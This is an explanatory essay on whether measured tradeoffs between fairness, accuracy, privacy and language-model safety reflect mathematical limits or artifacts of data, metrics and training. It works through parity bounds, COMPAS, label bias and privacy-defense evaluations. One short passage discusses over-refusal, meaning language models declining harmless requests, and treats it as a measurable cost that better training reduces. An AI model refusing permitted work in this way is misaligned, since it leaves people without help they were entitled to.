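# Are measured tradeoffs between fairness, privacy, safety and accuracy real or artifacts?

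## What a measured tradeoff is and what can produce one

In machine learning, a tradeoff or conflict between two properties is a pattern in which systems that score better on one property score worse on the other. Researchers have reported such patterns between accuracy and most other desirable qualities of a predictive model, such as equal treatment of groups, protection of the people in the training data, and resistance to manipulated inputs. For language models, they report a similar pattern between refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. These reports matter in practice because a regulator who believes that making a model fairer lowers its accuracy will ask how much accuracy to give up, while one who doubts it will ask why nobody has built a model that does better on both.

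A tradeoff is usually drawn as a curve. In *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, Cooper and Abrams (2021) illustrate it with a company that has a fixed amount of steel and can build cars or planes. Points on the curve represent combinations that use all the steel, points beyond it are out of reach, and points below it waste some steel. They argue that fairness researchers mostly take the curve for granted. Researchers run or cite experiments in which one score falls as another rises, then model the relation as an exchange without proving that it has to be one. Measured results may lie below the curve, like the output of a company that wastes steel, so a line through them doesn't establish the limit of what is achievable.

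### The properties

Accuracy is the share of cases in which a model's prediction Ŷ matches the recorded outcome Y, written P(Ŷ = Y). Recorded outcomes can be wrong, and systematic errors in them are called label bias. In Cooper and Abrams's example, if lenders marked creditworthy Black applicants as likely defaulters, a model that reproduces those labels will score as accurate.

Group fairness criteria compare decisions across groups such as men and women. Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive decisions. Violations are usually measured by the gap |P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0)|, where Ŷ is the decision and A marks the group. A bank that approves 50% of men and 38% of women has a gap of 12 points. Error-rate parity, which Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro introduced as "equalized odds" in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), requires equal false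 positive and false negative rates, so that P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) for both y = 0 and y = 1, where Y is the actual outcome. Among good payers, the bank would have to approve the same share of men as of women, and likewise among bad payers. The share of a group whose actual outcome is positive is its base rate. A model that makes no errors satisfies error-rate parity but violates demographic parity whenever the groups' base rates differ.

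Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one person's data barely changes the distribution of a training procedure's outputs. In its simplest form, the guarantee for a procedure M is that P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) for every set S of possible outputs and any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data. NIST, the US standards agency, describes the technique as a way to quantify the privacy risk to people whose information appears in a dataset, and epsilon (ε) is the measure of that risk. In membership inference, an attacker tries to guess whether a given record was in the training set. With ε = 1, the rate at which the attacker correctly flags members is at most 2.7 times the rate of wrongly flagging outsiders. With ε = 8, the factor is nearly 3,000, which is a weak guarantee. DP-SGD, the standard way to train a neural network with differential privacy, clips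 each example's gradient (the correction that the example contributes at a training step) and adds noise.

Adversarial robustness is a model's accuracy on inputs with small changes chosen to cause errors. More precisely, it is the probability that a prediction stays correct under every change up to a set size. For example, an attacker might shift the pixels of a cat photograph by a few shades so that the model misclassifies it, though a person still sees a cat. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, use "robustness" more broadly to also cover noise, shifting data and corrupted labels.

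The harmful compliance rate measures a language model's safety as the share of harmful requests that it answers with unsafe content. The over-refusal rate measures one kind of unhelpfulness, as the share of harmless requests that the model declines. Neither rate means much alone, because a model that declines every request is useless but still has a perfect harmful compliance rate of 0%, alongside an over-refusal rate of 100%.

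### Domination, frontiers and curves

One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every property compared and strictly better on at least one. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) applies this definition to three numbers: the error in one group, the error in the other, and the size of the fairness gap between them. Comparing the two groups' errors separately is stricter than comparing overall accuracy, because a model can improve overall while getting worse for the smaller group. Because the fairness gap is also compared, a system with a smaller gap than another is not dominated by it, even if it makes more errors for both groups.

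The true frontier for a given population and set of metrics consists of the systems that no possible system dominates. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) defines it for fairness as the best accuracy that any classifier could reach under a fairness constraint with unlimited data and computing power. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) proves that, for yes-or-no decisions and a wide range of fairness metrics, every system on the frontier amounts to a cutoff on the probability of a positive outcome, with a separate cutoff for each group. The frontier depends on what the decision maker knows about each person, so a bank's frontier changes when it starts to record rent payments.

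The reachable frontier is the set of best combinations achievable with the available data, computing power and methods. It lies on or inside the true frontier. The measured curve joins the scores of the systems a study built and tested, and it may lie well inside the reachable frontier.

Suppose a team trains a series of loan models with increasing pressure toward demographic parity. The most accurate model reaches 85% with a 12-point parity gap, the fairest reaches 80% with a 4-point gap, and the rest fall on a smooth line between them. Across the series, narrowing the gap by eight points lowers accuracy by five. Then someone tunes the training better and gets a model with 85% accuracy and a 4-point gap, which matches or beats every model in the series on both measures. The five-point loss was an artifact, the part of a measured conflict that disappears under correction. Closing the last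 four points of the gap may still reduce accuracy, and raising accuracy from 85% to 87% may still widen the gap.

### Where a measured conflict can come from

A mathematical limit is the only source of a measured tradeoff that better engineering can't remove. Suppose two groups of equal size have base rates of 60% and 40%, and a model approves the same share, s percent, of each. Per hundred people, it makes at least |60 − s| errors in one group and at least |s − 40| in the other. The average is at least 10, so no model with a zero gap in approval rates can exceed 90% accuracy on this population. With a 4-point gap the ceiling is 92%, which leaves room for the better-tuned loan model. Showing that a tradeoff is a mathematical limit requires a derivation of this kind. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, prove a general version and conclude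 that it constrains only systems that are already extremely accurate. They add that room below the ceiling doesn't guarantee a usable model, since the calculation assumes knowledge of everyone's true outcome.

Too little data or computing power can also keep both scores low. An auditor can test for this by adding more and checking whether the frontier moves outward, but that is expensive for large models. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for how the frontier shifts with model size and the amount of data. An auditor can fit the formula on as few as seven small models and extrapolate to the large one. The formula covers demographic parity and a single measure of predictive loss, and the paper's experiments use synthetic data, so its usefulness on real systems is still unknown.

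A benchmark's design can understate a tradeoff as well as exaggerate it. More than 300 fairness papers have used the Adult dataset, which comes from a 1994 US census survey, to predict whether a person earns over $50,000. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) found that this cutoff sits at the 76th percentile of income overall, but at the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. Because most people in those two groups earn less than the cutoff, a model can score well on them by almost always predicting "no". When the researchers rebuilt the data with actual incomes and moved the cutoff to around $25,000, the accuracy loss from enforcing parity became considerably larger. The original benchmark had therefore understated the conflict. Researchers can test whether a measured tradeoff is an artifact by varying the benchmark designers' choices and checking whether the tradeoff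 persists.

Missing outcomes are a related but harder problem. A lender learns about repayment only from people who got a loan, so it can't measure the model's accuracy on applicants who were turned down. Liu and colleagues check whether a conclusion holds for every possible set of missing outcomes. When accuracy means the rate of correct decisions and fairness means demographic parity, the observed data are sometimes enough to show that a system is not on the frontier. In those cases, they can construct a single alternative that improves accuracy for both groups without widening the demographic parity gap, whatever the missing outcomes are.

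The effect of metric choice is easy to check, because an analyst can rescore the same models on another defensible metric without retraining them. The simplest example is the perfect predictor that fails demographic parity but passes error-rate parity. Wilms and Heitz give a stranger example, using a fairness metric that counts both the harm of needless medical treatment and the benefit of needed treatment. On their synthetic population, most of the frontier consists of rules that treat the people *least* likely to be sick in one of the groups. Such a rule is optimal on these metrics, but I doubt any hospital would adopt it.

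Weak optimization means that the training method fails to find models that the data and computing budget allow. Wilms and Heitz compared a published frontier-tracing method on the Adult data with a logistic regression trained on 5,000 people, for which they tried 100 × 100 combinations of group cutoffs. The simpler approach dominated the published curve. Its lead could come partly from using group membership, which the published method did not have. But it also won at the point of highest accuracy, where the best cutoff is the same for both groups and knowing the group does not help. The published method lost there because it blurred a cutoff that should have been sharp. Comparison with a strong, simple baseline is therefore the test for weak optimization, and Cruz and Hardt's study of postprocessing (leaving a model's scores alone and setting a separate cutoff for each group) applies it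 on a large scale.

The training goal can produce a tradeoff. *Refusal training* teaches a language model to either answer or decline each request, which works badly for questions with both innocent and dangerous uses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's alternative, which rewards safe content and helpfulness jointly. GPT-5, trained this way, was both safer and more helpful on such dual-use questions than the earlier o3. The two models differ in other ways too, so the new goal may not explain the whole gain, but the result does show that o3 had not reached the limit of how safe and helpful a model can be at once.

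Random variation can produce a measured tradeoff and is easy to overlook. In *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024) evaluated the same model on two draws of test data from COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending. One fairness-accuracy curve looked clearly worse than the other for accuracies between 62% and 66%. They address this by putting a confidence interval around the whole curve. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound they use, gives a margin of about 4.3 points either way for an accuracy measured on 1,000 people, at 95% confidence. On a test set of that size, the intervals around the loan team's 85% and 80% would overlap. Retraining with new random seeds reveals another source of variation, because the same procedure can produce equally accurate models with quite different group gaps.

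### What counts as proof

A claim that two properties must conflict is a claim about all possible systems, so one better system refutes it. Failing to find a better system doesn't prove the claim, because the search may have been too short or limited to the wrong kind of model. Proving it requires a lower bound on errors, which shows that every system with a gap below a given size makes at least a certain number of errors, as in the calculation with base rates of 60% and 40%.

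A system refutes a measured tradeoff only if its results hold on data that played no part in choosing it. Laufer and colleagues point out that, as long as no two applicants are identical, a rule can always achieve perfect accuracy on one dataset and zero disparity on another by memorizing who is in them. Such a rule is useless for new applicants. Training many models and reporting the one that did best on the test data carries a milder form of the same risk.

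In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) retrain a model repeatedly and compute a limit that, with high probability, the gain from one more retraining won't exceed. On credit and housing data, the gains fell to hundredths of a percent per new model after about 60 models, which is a good reason to stop retraining. But the limit applies only to more models from the same procedure, so a failed search is not evidence about a different model type, better features or more data.

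Exhaustive search is not practical in general. Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether a less discriminatory alternative exists is NP-complete, even with full information about the population, which means that no efficient general method is known. They also show that an efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the best alternative, so the difficulty of the exact problem is a poor reason not to search. Vidal and Ferry argue for exact optimization, which can prove that nothing better exists within a specified class of models. Heuristic training can't prove this, but exact methods are still hard to apply to large models.

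Wang and colleagues computed an upper estimate of the true frontier and measured how far existing methods fall short of it. On standard tabular datasets, given enough data, the leading methods came close. This is consistent with the poor curve that Wilms and Heitz found on the Adult dataset, because the room for artifacts depends on the method that produced the curve, and is small when a good method is used on a heavily studied dataset.

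### The opposite error

A study can also miss a conflict that exists, called a hidden conflict, because its test of one property is too weak. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) re-examined five privacy defenses that offer no formal guarantee but seemed to protect training data with little loss of accuracy. The original evaluations had averaged leakage over the whole dataset and often used attacks that ignored how the defense worked. Aerni and colleagues adapted the attack to each defense, aimed it at the most vulnerable records, and found leakage about ten times higher.

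One successful attack shows that a model leaks, but a failed attack may only mean that the attack was weak. Covering attacks that nobody has tried takes a guarantee such as differential privacy. The five evaluations also had the usual artifact of a weak baseline. None compared its defense with a version of DP-SGD that exceeded 80% accuracy on the image benchmark CIFAR-10. Aerni and colleagues tuned DP-SGD to at least 88%, which required giving up any meaningful formal guarantee, and it leaked less than all five defenses at similar accuracy.

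## Accuracy and fairness: what the definitions force

Whether accuracy and fairness must conflict depends first on the fairness metric. Suppose older and younger people apply for a difficult college course, and 50% of the older applicants and 30% of the younger ones would pass it. A perfect predictor of who would pass makes no errors in either group, so it satisfies error-rate parity without any loss of accuracy. But admitting everyone it predicts will pass means admitting 50% of the older applicants and 30% of the younger ones, a demographic parity gap of 20 percentage points.

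Closing that gap makes at least 10% of all decisions wrong, as it did with base rates of 60% and 40%. For example, if the college admits half of each group, at least 20 of every 100 younger applicants get in and fail.

### The general bound

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove the general version. Write p₀ and p₁ for the two base rates and Err₀ and Err₁ for the error rates within each group. Under demographic parity,

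Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁|.

A group's rate of positive decisions can differ from its base rate only because of errors, so the difference is at most the group's error rate. Demographic parity gives both groups the same rate of positive decisions, q. The distance between the base rates p₀ and p₁ is at most the distance from p₀ to q plus the distance from q to p₁, so Err₀ + Err₁ must be at least |p₀ − p₁|. If a parity gap of size g remains, this bound falls to |p₀ − p₁| − g. The proof assumes nothing about the model, so it covers every algorithm, but it does assume that the recorded outcomes are correct (label bias is a separate problem).

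The bound gives both groups equal weight, while overall accuracy weights them by size. If only one applicant in ten were younger, the college could admit half of each group and get 2% of its decisions wrong, but all of those errors would fall on younger applicants, a fifth of whom would get the wrong decision. Zhao and Gordon warn about this case. A small loss of overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence that parity reduced accuracy only slightly for each group.

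They also ran an experiment on the Adult data, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earn over $50,000. They trained a neural network to predict income, then retrained it with a second network that predicts a person's sex from the first network's internal features. In retraining, the first network also learned to make sex hard to predict. Without the second network, the overall error was 15.7% and the parity gap was 18.9 points. With moderate weight on hiding sex, the gap fell to 3.2 points and the error rose to 16.6%. With the strongest weight, the gap was 2.8 points and the error was 20.1%.

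The bound doesn't explain these numbers, although they are consistent with it and Zhao and Gordon read them as confirming their theory. The original network's error rates for men and women already summed to 27.5 points, well above the 19.7-point minimum that the base rates require at zero gap. So the bound alone doesn't show that this network had to lose any accuracy to reach parity.

The last step also looks like an artifact. Changing the moderate network's decisions for 0.4% of women could close another 0.4 points of the gap. Women are a third of the sample, so even if every changed decision were wrong, the overall error would rise by less than 0.2 points. The stronger pressure raised it by 3.5 points. Nearly all of that loss came from the training method, at least if the decision rule may take sex into account.

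### What parity costs an imperfect predictor

Real predictors make errors, and for them the bound is only a minimum. Suppose the college scores applicants as high or low. In both age groups, high scorers have a 90% chance of passing and low scorers have a 10% chance. Half of the older applicants and a quarter of the younger ones score high, which reproduces the base rates of 50% and 30%.

The most accurate rule admits only the high scorers, and all of them. It gets 10% of decisions wrong in each group, but it admits 90% of the older applicants who would pass and 75% of the younger ones. The false positive rate is 10% for the older group and 3.6% for the younger. These differences arise even though nothing is wrong with the score. Three quarters of younger applicants are low scorers, so the few low scorers who would pass make up a larger share of those who would pass than in the older group.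 One cutoff applied to groups with different mixes of scores will usually produce different error rates.

The college can restore parity by treating the same score differently in the two groups. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* describes how to do this at the lowest cost, and also defines a weaker criterion, *equal opportunity*, which requires only that people who would succeed have the same chance of a positive decision in every group. For the college, the cheapest rules are these:

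| Requirement | Older applicants admitted | Younger applicants admitted | Wrong decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All high scorers | All high scorers | 10% |
| Equal opportunity | 83% of high scorers | All high scorers | 13.3% |
| Error-rate parity | 85% of high scorers | All high scorers, 5% of low scorers | 14.6% |
| Demographic parity | 50% of high scorers | All high scorers | 20% |

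The first rule's error rates already sum to 20 points, the minimum the base-rate bound allows, but demographic parity still doubles the errors.

This college has to hold lotteries because its score takes only two values. With a finely graded score, separate cutoffs are enough for demographic parity or equal opportunity, but error-rate parity usually still needs some randomness. As the cutoff for a group moves, its true and false positive rates trace out an ROC curve. Error-rate parity requires both groups to be at the same point, but their curves may meet only at the ends, where the rule accepts everyone or no one. Choosing randomly between two cutoffs lets the rule reach points below a group's curve. The best rule therefore performs only as well as the lower of the two curves allows, so both groups get predictions as poor as those for the group that is harder to predict.

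The same paper estimates these costs on 301,536 credit scores from 2003, for a hypothetical lender that profits from any borrower with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. A single cutoff for all races kept 99.3% of the maximum profit. Equal opportunity kept 92.8%, error-rate parity 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. These figures shouldn't be read as a real lender's losses. "Default" meant falling 90 days behind on any account, which is far more common than defaulting on one new loan. The paper uses that outcome partly because it makes the differences between the criteria easier to see.

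The definitions rank in the same order as in the college example, but better information affects the loss from each one differently. The credit scores predicted default less well for minority borrowers than for white ones. A lender under error-rate parity has a reason to improve the predictions for minority borrowers, since its profits depend on the worst-predicted group. If the college's score became perfect, error-rate parity would add no error, but demographic parity would still add 10 points.

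### Why the first steps toward parity are cheap

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, derive how much accuracy the best possible rule loses when it must meet a fairness requirement. The loss is the total increase in expected errors across everyone whose decision differs from the one the most accurate rule would make. For a person with probability p of a positive outcome, changing the decision raises the chance of an error by |2p − 1|. Refusing a person with a 90% chance of a positive outcome adds 0.8 expected errors, and refusing one with a 52% chance adds only 0.04.

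A well-chosen rule first changes the decisions that reduce accuracy least, so closing the first few points of a gap loses little accuracy, and each further point loses at least as much as the one before. Menon and Williamson prove that the frontier has this convex shape when the gap is a difference between rates. Their proof doesn't carry over to the ratio of rates, which US employment guidelines use in the "80% rule". The convex shape offers a rough check on published results. If a method loses a lot of accuracy for its first small gain in parity and little for later gains, it is probably not on the frontier.

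Some fairness requirements also leave accuracy unchanged, because they allow a gap at least as large as the one the most accurate rule already has. Menon and Williamson show that the range of such requirements is wider when the features reveal little about group membership, or when the people likely to succeed are not also the people likely to belong to one particular group. The range is narrow for the college because high scorers are disproportionately older.

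### Conflicts between fairness metrics

By one further standard, the college's single cutoff was fair from the start. Of the applicants it admitted, 90% passed in both groups. This property is *predictive parity*: a positive prediction is right equally often in every group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proves that an imperfect predictor can't have both predictive parity and error-rate parity when base rates differ. The proof rests on an identity that holds within any group:

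FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, p is the base rate, and PPV is the share of positive predictions that are correct. If PPV is 90% and FNR is 10% in both groups, a group with a base rate of 50% must have an FPR of 10%, and a group with a base rate of 30% must have an FPR of 4.3%. Equalizing the two FPRs would require PPV or FNR to differ between the groups.

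Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind the score, answered that a high-risk rating was equally predictive for both groups. Both were right. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, so a score that was equally predictive for both groups was bound to fail ProPublica's test to some degree. The choice between the two standards matters to defendants. If a high-risk rating adds a year to a sentence, a 20-point difference in false positive rates means a difference of about ten weeks in the average sentence among people who would not reoffend.

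Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores rather than yes-or-no predictions. They consider three conditions:

- Within each group, of the people with a score of 70%, 70% turn out positive, and likewise for every other score (*calibration*).
- People who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups.
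- People who turn out negative have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. Let p be a group's base rate, y the average score of its positives and x that of its negatives. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate, so py + (1 − p)x = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). This gives x = 1 − y for the older applicants and x = 3/7 × (1 − y) for the younger ones. The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, and both equations then hold only when x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. Human judges face the same limit as algorithms, since the proof does not depend on how the scores are produced.

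Both theorems describe conflicts between fairness metrics, although people sometimes wrongly cite them as conflicts between fairness and accuracy. A perfectly accurate predictor satisfies every condition in both. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can nearly satisfy all three of their conditions only if it is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Fairness can still conflict with accuracy indirectly. With an imperfect calibrated score, the most accurate rule is a single cutoff for all groups, and a college that wants equal error rates has to depart from it. The table above shows the resulting loss of accuracy.

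### Why the true frontier consists of cutoffs

The rules in the table were the best available for one toy score. Wilms and Heitz prove for a much wider class of problems that every system on the frontier applies a cutoff to each group's probabilities. Their theorem assumes that the decision and the outcome are both yes-or-no, and that the decision maker's gain depends only on those two things and is higher for the right decision. The benefit or harm to the person may depend only on the decision, the outcome and the person's group. The fairness measure must be a single score computed from each group's average benefit, and the rule must be allowed to use group membership.

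The proof works by exchange. Under demographic parity, suppose a rule refuses an older applicant with a 70% chance of passing and admits another older applicant with a 40% chance. Swapping the two decisions leaves the older group's admission rate, and therefore the parity gap, unchanged, but raises the expected number of correct decisions. The original rule was therefore not on the frontier. Such swaps can improve the rule until everyone in the group above some cutoff is admitted and everyone below it is refused. For other metrics, the two changes need different sizes to keep the group's average benefit fixed, but the reasoning is the same.

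*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) examined pretrial release in Broward County and found that the tradeoff there can be large. That paper and *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* had already proved cutoff results for exact parity on particular metrics. Wilms and Heitz add partial fairness, so their theorem describes the whole frontier and not just the end where parity is exact. They also allow fairness criteria other than equality, such as how well the worst-off group does. The theorem allows only one fairness score at a time, so it leaves out error-rate parity, which combines two. Error-rate parity is also the case in which the college needed a mixture of cutoffs.

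For demographic parity, or parity in either error rate alone, the rule always selects people above the cutoff. *Upper cutoffs*, which select the people below, can be optimal when a positive decision helps some people and harms others. In Wilms and Heitz's medical example, treatment gives a sick patient a benefit of 1 and a healthy patient a harm of 1, so it helps on average only when the chance of illness is above 50%. The decision maker, however, gains from treating anyone whose chance is above 33%. One group is sicker on average and so benefits more from treatment, and fairness means the groups must have the same average benefit.

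The frontier closes the gap between the groups partly by making the sicker group worse off. As the permitted difference shrinks, the rule treats more members of that group who are probably healthy, which harms them and lowers the group's average. Once the rule treats the entire group, the average can fall further only if it withholds treatment from people likely to benefit, and the most efficient way to do that is to start with those most likely to be sick. The mathematics is correct, but the metric is flawed because it counts harm to the better-off group as progress. Upper cutoffs, which exclude the people with the highest scores, can also appear under predictive parity, where a rule can lower one group's success rate to match the other's by admitting weaker candidates.

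An auditor can locate this frontier from each group's distribution of probabilities (how many members have a 10% chance of success, how many have 20%, and so on), without a model that ranks individuals well. Wilms and Heitz point out that this distribution is easier to estimate than each person's probability, though using a rule on the frontier still requires individual predictions.

On the Adult data, Wilms and Heitz's simple cutoffs beat PF-SMG, a published algorithm by Suyun Liu and Luis Nunes Vicente. PF-SMG trains a model to minimize a smooth stand-in for the error rate and an approximation of the parity gap at the same time, so it doesn't directly optimize either of the quantities on the final plot. Wilms and Heitz ran the original code with its original settings on the same training and test split as their own method. They chose their best pairs of cutoffs on the same 40,222 people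 they used for scoring, which makes their result look slightly better than it should, but two cutoffs leave little room for overfitting on a test set of that size. Their curve is only an estimate of the true frontier, because a better predictor than logistic regression could achieve better tradeoffs.

### When rules may not use group membership

PF-SMG made its decisions without data on anyone's sex. To reconstruct how it decided, Wilms and Heitz sorted people into 25 bins by estimated probability and counted the positive decisions for men and women in each bin. At a parity gap of 5 points, the algorithm applied a lower cutoff to one sex than to the other, though the cutoffs were not sharp. The other features carried enough information about sex for the algorithm to approximate the rule that the theorem predicts.

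A decision maker who knows group membership can still choose a rule that ignores it, so removing membership from the inputs can worsen the best achievable tradeoff or leave it unchanged, but cannot improve it. Menon and Williamson work out the best rule in each case. With membership as an input, each group gets one fixed cutoff. Without it, each person's cutoff depends on how likely they are to belong to the group, given the rest of their file. Suppose the best cutoffs with membership are 60% for older applicants and 40% for younger ones. With the same weight on parity, an applicant whose file suggests an 80% chance of being older would face a cutoff of 56%. Some younger applicants will have files that suggest they are older and will face a stricter cutoff as a result, and those mistakes lower accuracy, parity or both. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025)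 extends this kind of individual adjustment to several sensitive characteristics at once.

Fairness can reduce accuracy much more when the other features are poor predictors of group membership. If the college sees only the score and not the applicant's age, it must admit the same fraction of high scorers from both groups, and the same fraction of low scorers. Because the groups contain different shares of high scorers, their admission rates can match, as demographic parity requires, only if high and low scorers have the same chance of admission, which makes the score useless. The best the college can do is refuse everyone, which gets 40% of decisions wrong. Demographic parity raised the error from 10% to 20% when the college could use age, and raises it to 40% when it can't, so 20 of the 30 points come from the ban on using age. Under equal opportunity or error-rate parity, the college also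 can't do better than refusing everyone if it sees only the score.

Real datasets usually contain more clues to group membership than this, so the penalty should be smaller, though its size will vary by dataset. Wilms and Heitz note that the law may forbid decisions that depend on group membership. If it does, part of a measured conflict between accuracy and fairness comes from the legal restriction, and researchers can isolate that part by computing the frontier with and without group membership as an input. There may be good reasons for the restriction, but it doesn't reliably prevent different treatment, as PF-SMG's cutoffs show. Wilms and Heitz leave open whether a court should regard a model that has learned such cutoffs indirectly as different from one that applies them openly.

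## Accuracy and fairness: biased labels and narrow data

The base-rate bound treats the recorded outcomes as correct. When errors in those records disadvantage one group, part of a fairer model's apparent loss of accuracy comes from reproducing fewer of those errors.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and half of each group is qualified. The managers who rated them judged every man correctly but marked 20 of the 50 qualified women as unqualified. The records then show base rates of 50% for men and 30% for women. Three hiring rules would score as follows:

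| Rule | Men hired | Women hired | Accuracy on the records | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the records | 50 | 30 | 100% | 90% |
| Hire everyone who is qualified | 50 | 50 | 90% | 100% |
| Follow the records, then add 20 women at random | 50 | 50 | 90% | 86% |

The second rule makes no mistakes but appears to be ten points worse than the first, because each correct decision about a misjudged woman counts as an error. The third rule also reaches parity, but it does worse than the biased rule because most of the women it adds really are unqualified. Parity therefore helps here only if the rule adds qualified women, and nobody could tell the second rule from the third using the records alone.

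A model trained on biased labels can sometimes still lead to correct decisions. In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2023) analyze label errors that depend only on a person's group and true outcome. If managers overlook 40% of qualified women at random, a woman with a 70% chance of being qualified has a 42% chance of a good rating. Every woman's estimate shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking among women is still correct, and lowering their cutoff from 50% to 30% restores the right decisions. Separate cutoffs for each group raise accuracy in this case. But if the managers mainly overlooked women who had worked part-time, the ranking would also be wrong, and a lower cutoff wouldn't correct it.

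Favier and colleagues give an example of label bias from US health care, where an algorithm used the cost of past care to represent how sick patients were. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so Black patients were sicker on average at the same risk score.

### Experiments with a known amount of bias

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, simulated data so they would know the correct labels. They made true outcomes unrelated to group, then added label bias and varied its strength. They trained ordinary classifiers and three kinds designed for fairness on the biased labels, and scored each one against both the biased and the true labels. They measured fairness as the ratio of the two groups' selection rates, and accuracy with a version of the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with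 the share of actual positives found. Each result is an average over ten datasets.

The fairer classifiers scored better than the ordinary classifier when measured against the true labels, and their lead grew as the label bias increased. They sometimes scored worse when measured against the biased labels, as in most published studies.

This result was nearly built in, since the true outcomes satisfied parity by design. Wick and colleagues acknowledge that it can look circular, but reply that a classifier that guesses at random is also fair, so parity didn't guarantee a gain in accuracy. They ran a more informative test on COMPAS, the reoffending dataset, treating the recorded outcomes as true and adding artificial bias to them. When they resampled the data to equalize the groups' base rates, fairness again improved accuracy. When they kept the original, unequal base rates, enforcing parity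 lowered accuracy even against the "true" labels when the added bias was small, and raised it only when the bias was large enough. The effect of parity on accuracy therefore depends on how large the label bias is relative to the difference in base rates.

They also tested *selection bias*, which arises when the people in a dataset don't represent the population. Favier and colleagues suspect it in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. The authority's data relied heavily on tips from the public, who may have been quicker to report foreigners.

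Selection bias can make a fairness method overcorrect. Suppose that half of each group is qualified, as before, and the labels are now correct, but half of the qualified women are missing from the training data. The sample then has 50 qualified and 50 unqualified men, but 25 qualified and 50 unqualified women. A perfect rule selects half of the men in this sample and a third of the women, so it appears unfair. Forcing parity on the sample means also selecting 12 or 13 unqualified women. In the full population, the same rule would select about 62% of women and 50% of men. Favier and colleagues prove that the problem is general. Selection bias distorts the measured parity gap, whereas label bias leaves the mix of people unchanged, so a gap measured on data with biased labels is still accurate.

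Wick and colleagues saw this overshoot in two of their three fairness methods. The third, which they designed, measured selection rates on a separate, representative sample of unlabeled people. It stayed close to parity at every level of selection bias and was more accurate than the ordinary classifier, even when they scored it against biased labels. Using it in a real project would require such a sample.

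### A test with real labels

In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used real data on 856 students that recorded both how people guessed each student would do at school and how the student actually did. They trained fairness methods on the guesses. Fairer models were less accurate when scored against other guesses but more accurate when scored against the actual results. The methods with the best tradeoff on the guesses tended to do worst on the actual results.

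This is better evidence than a simulation because nobody chose the form of the bias, but it comes from one small dataset. Even if all 856 students were in the test set, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of 4.6 percentage points either way for one model's accuracy. Defrance and colleagues note that actual school results probably carry some bias too, and that datasets with paired labels are rare and often small.

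### Ideal data and the problem of testing

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, study a different source of conflict. They assume that the labels are correct but that the features separate qualified from unqualified people less clearly in one group. In their example, half of each group is qualified. Qualified people average 4 points on an exam in both groups, while unqualified people average 0 in the advantaged group and 1 in the disadvantaged group. Within each group, the scores of qualified and unqualified people are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

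The most accurate cutoffs are 2 for the advantaged group and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group. They wrongly reject 2.3% of qualified people in the first group and 6.7% in the second. Lowering the second cutoff to 2 equalizes these rates, as equal opportunity requires, but lets in 15.9% of the disadvantaged group's unqualified members. The error rate in that group rises from 6.7% to 9.1%.

Dutta and colleagues prove that one can always construct an "ideal" distribution of features for the disadvantaged group under which the fair rule is also the most accurate. In the example, it's enough to suppose that the group's unqualified members averaged 0 points, like those in the other group. A cutoff of 2 is then best for both groups, and each has an error rate of 2.3%. The proof measures how well the features separate qualified from unqualified people with *Chernoff information*, an approximation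 to the lowest achievable error:

C(P₀, P₁) = −min log Σ P₀(x)^(1−u) P₁(x)^u, with the minimum over u between 0 and 1.

P₀ and P₁ are the distributions of features among unqualified and qualified people. The value is 2 for the advantaged group and 1.125 for the disadvantaged group. Under the ideal distribution, the disadvantaged group's value rises to 2.

The theorem doesn't show that any real population resembles an ideal distribution, because such distributions always exist mathematically and, as Dutta and colleagues note, are not unique. A lender that adopted the fair cutoff today would still make the extra errors.

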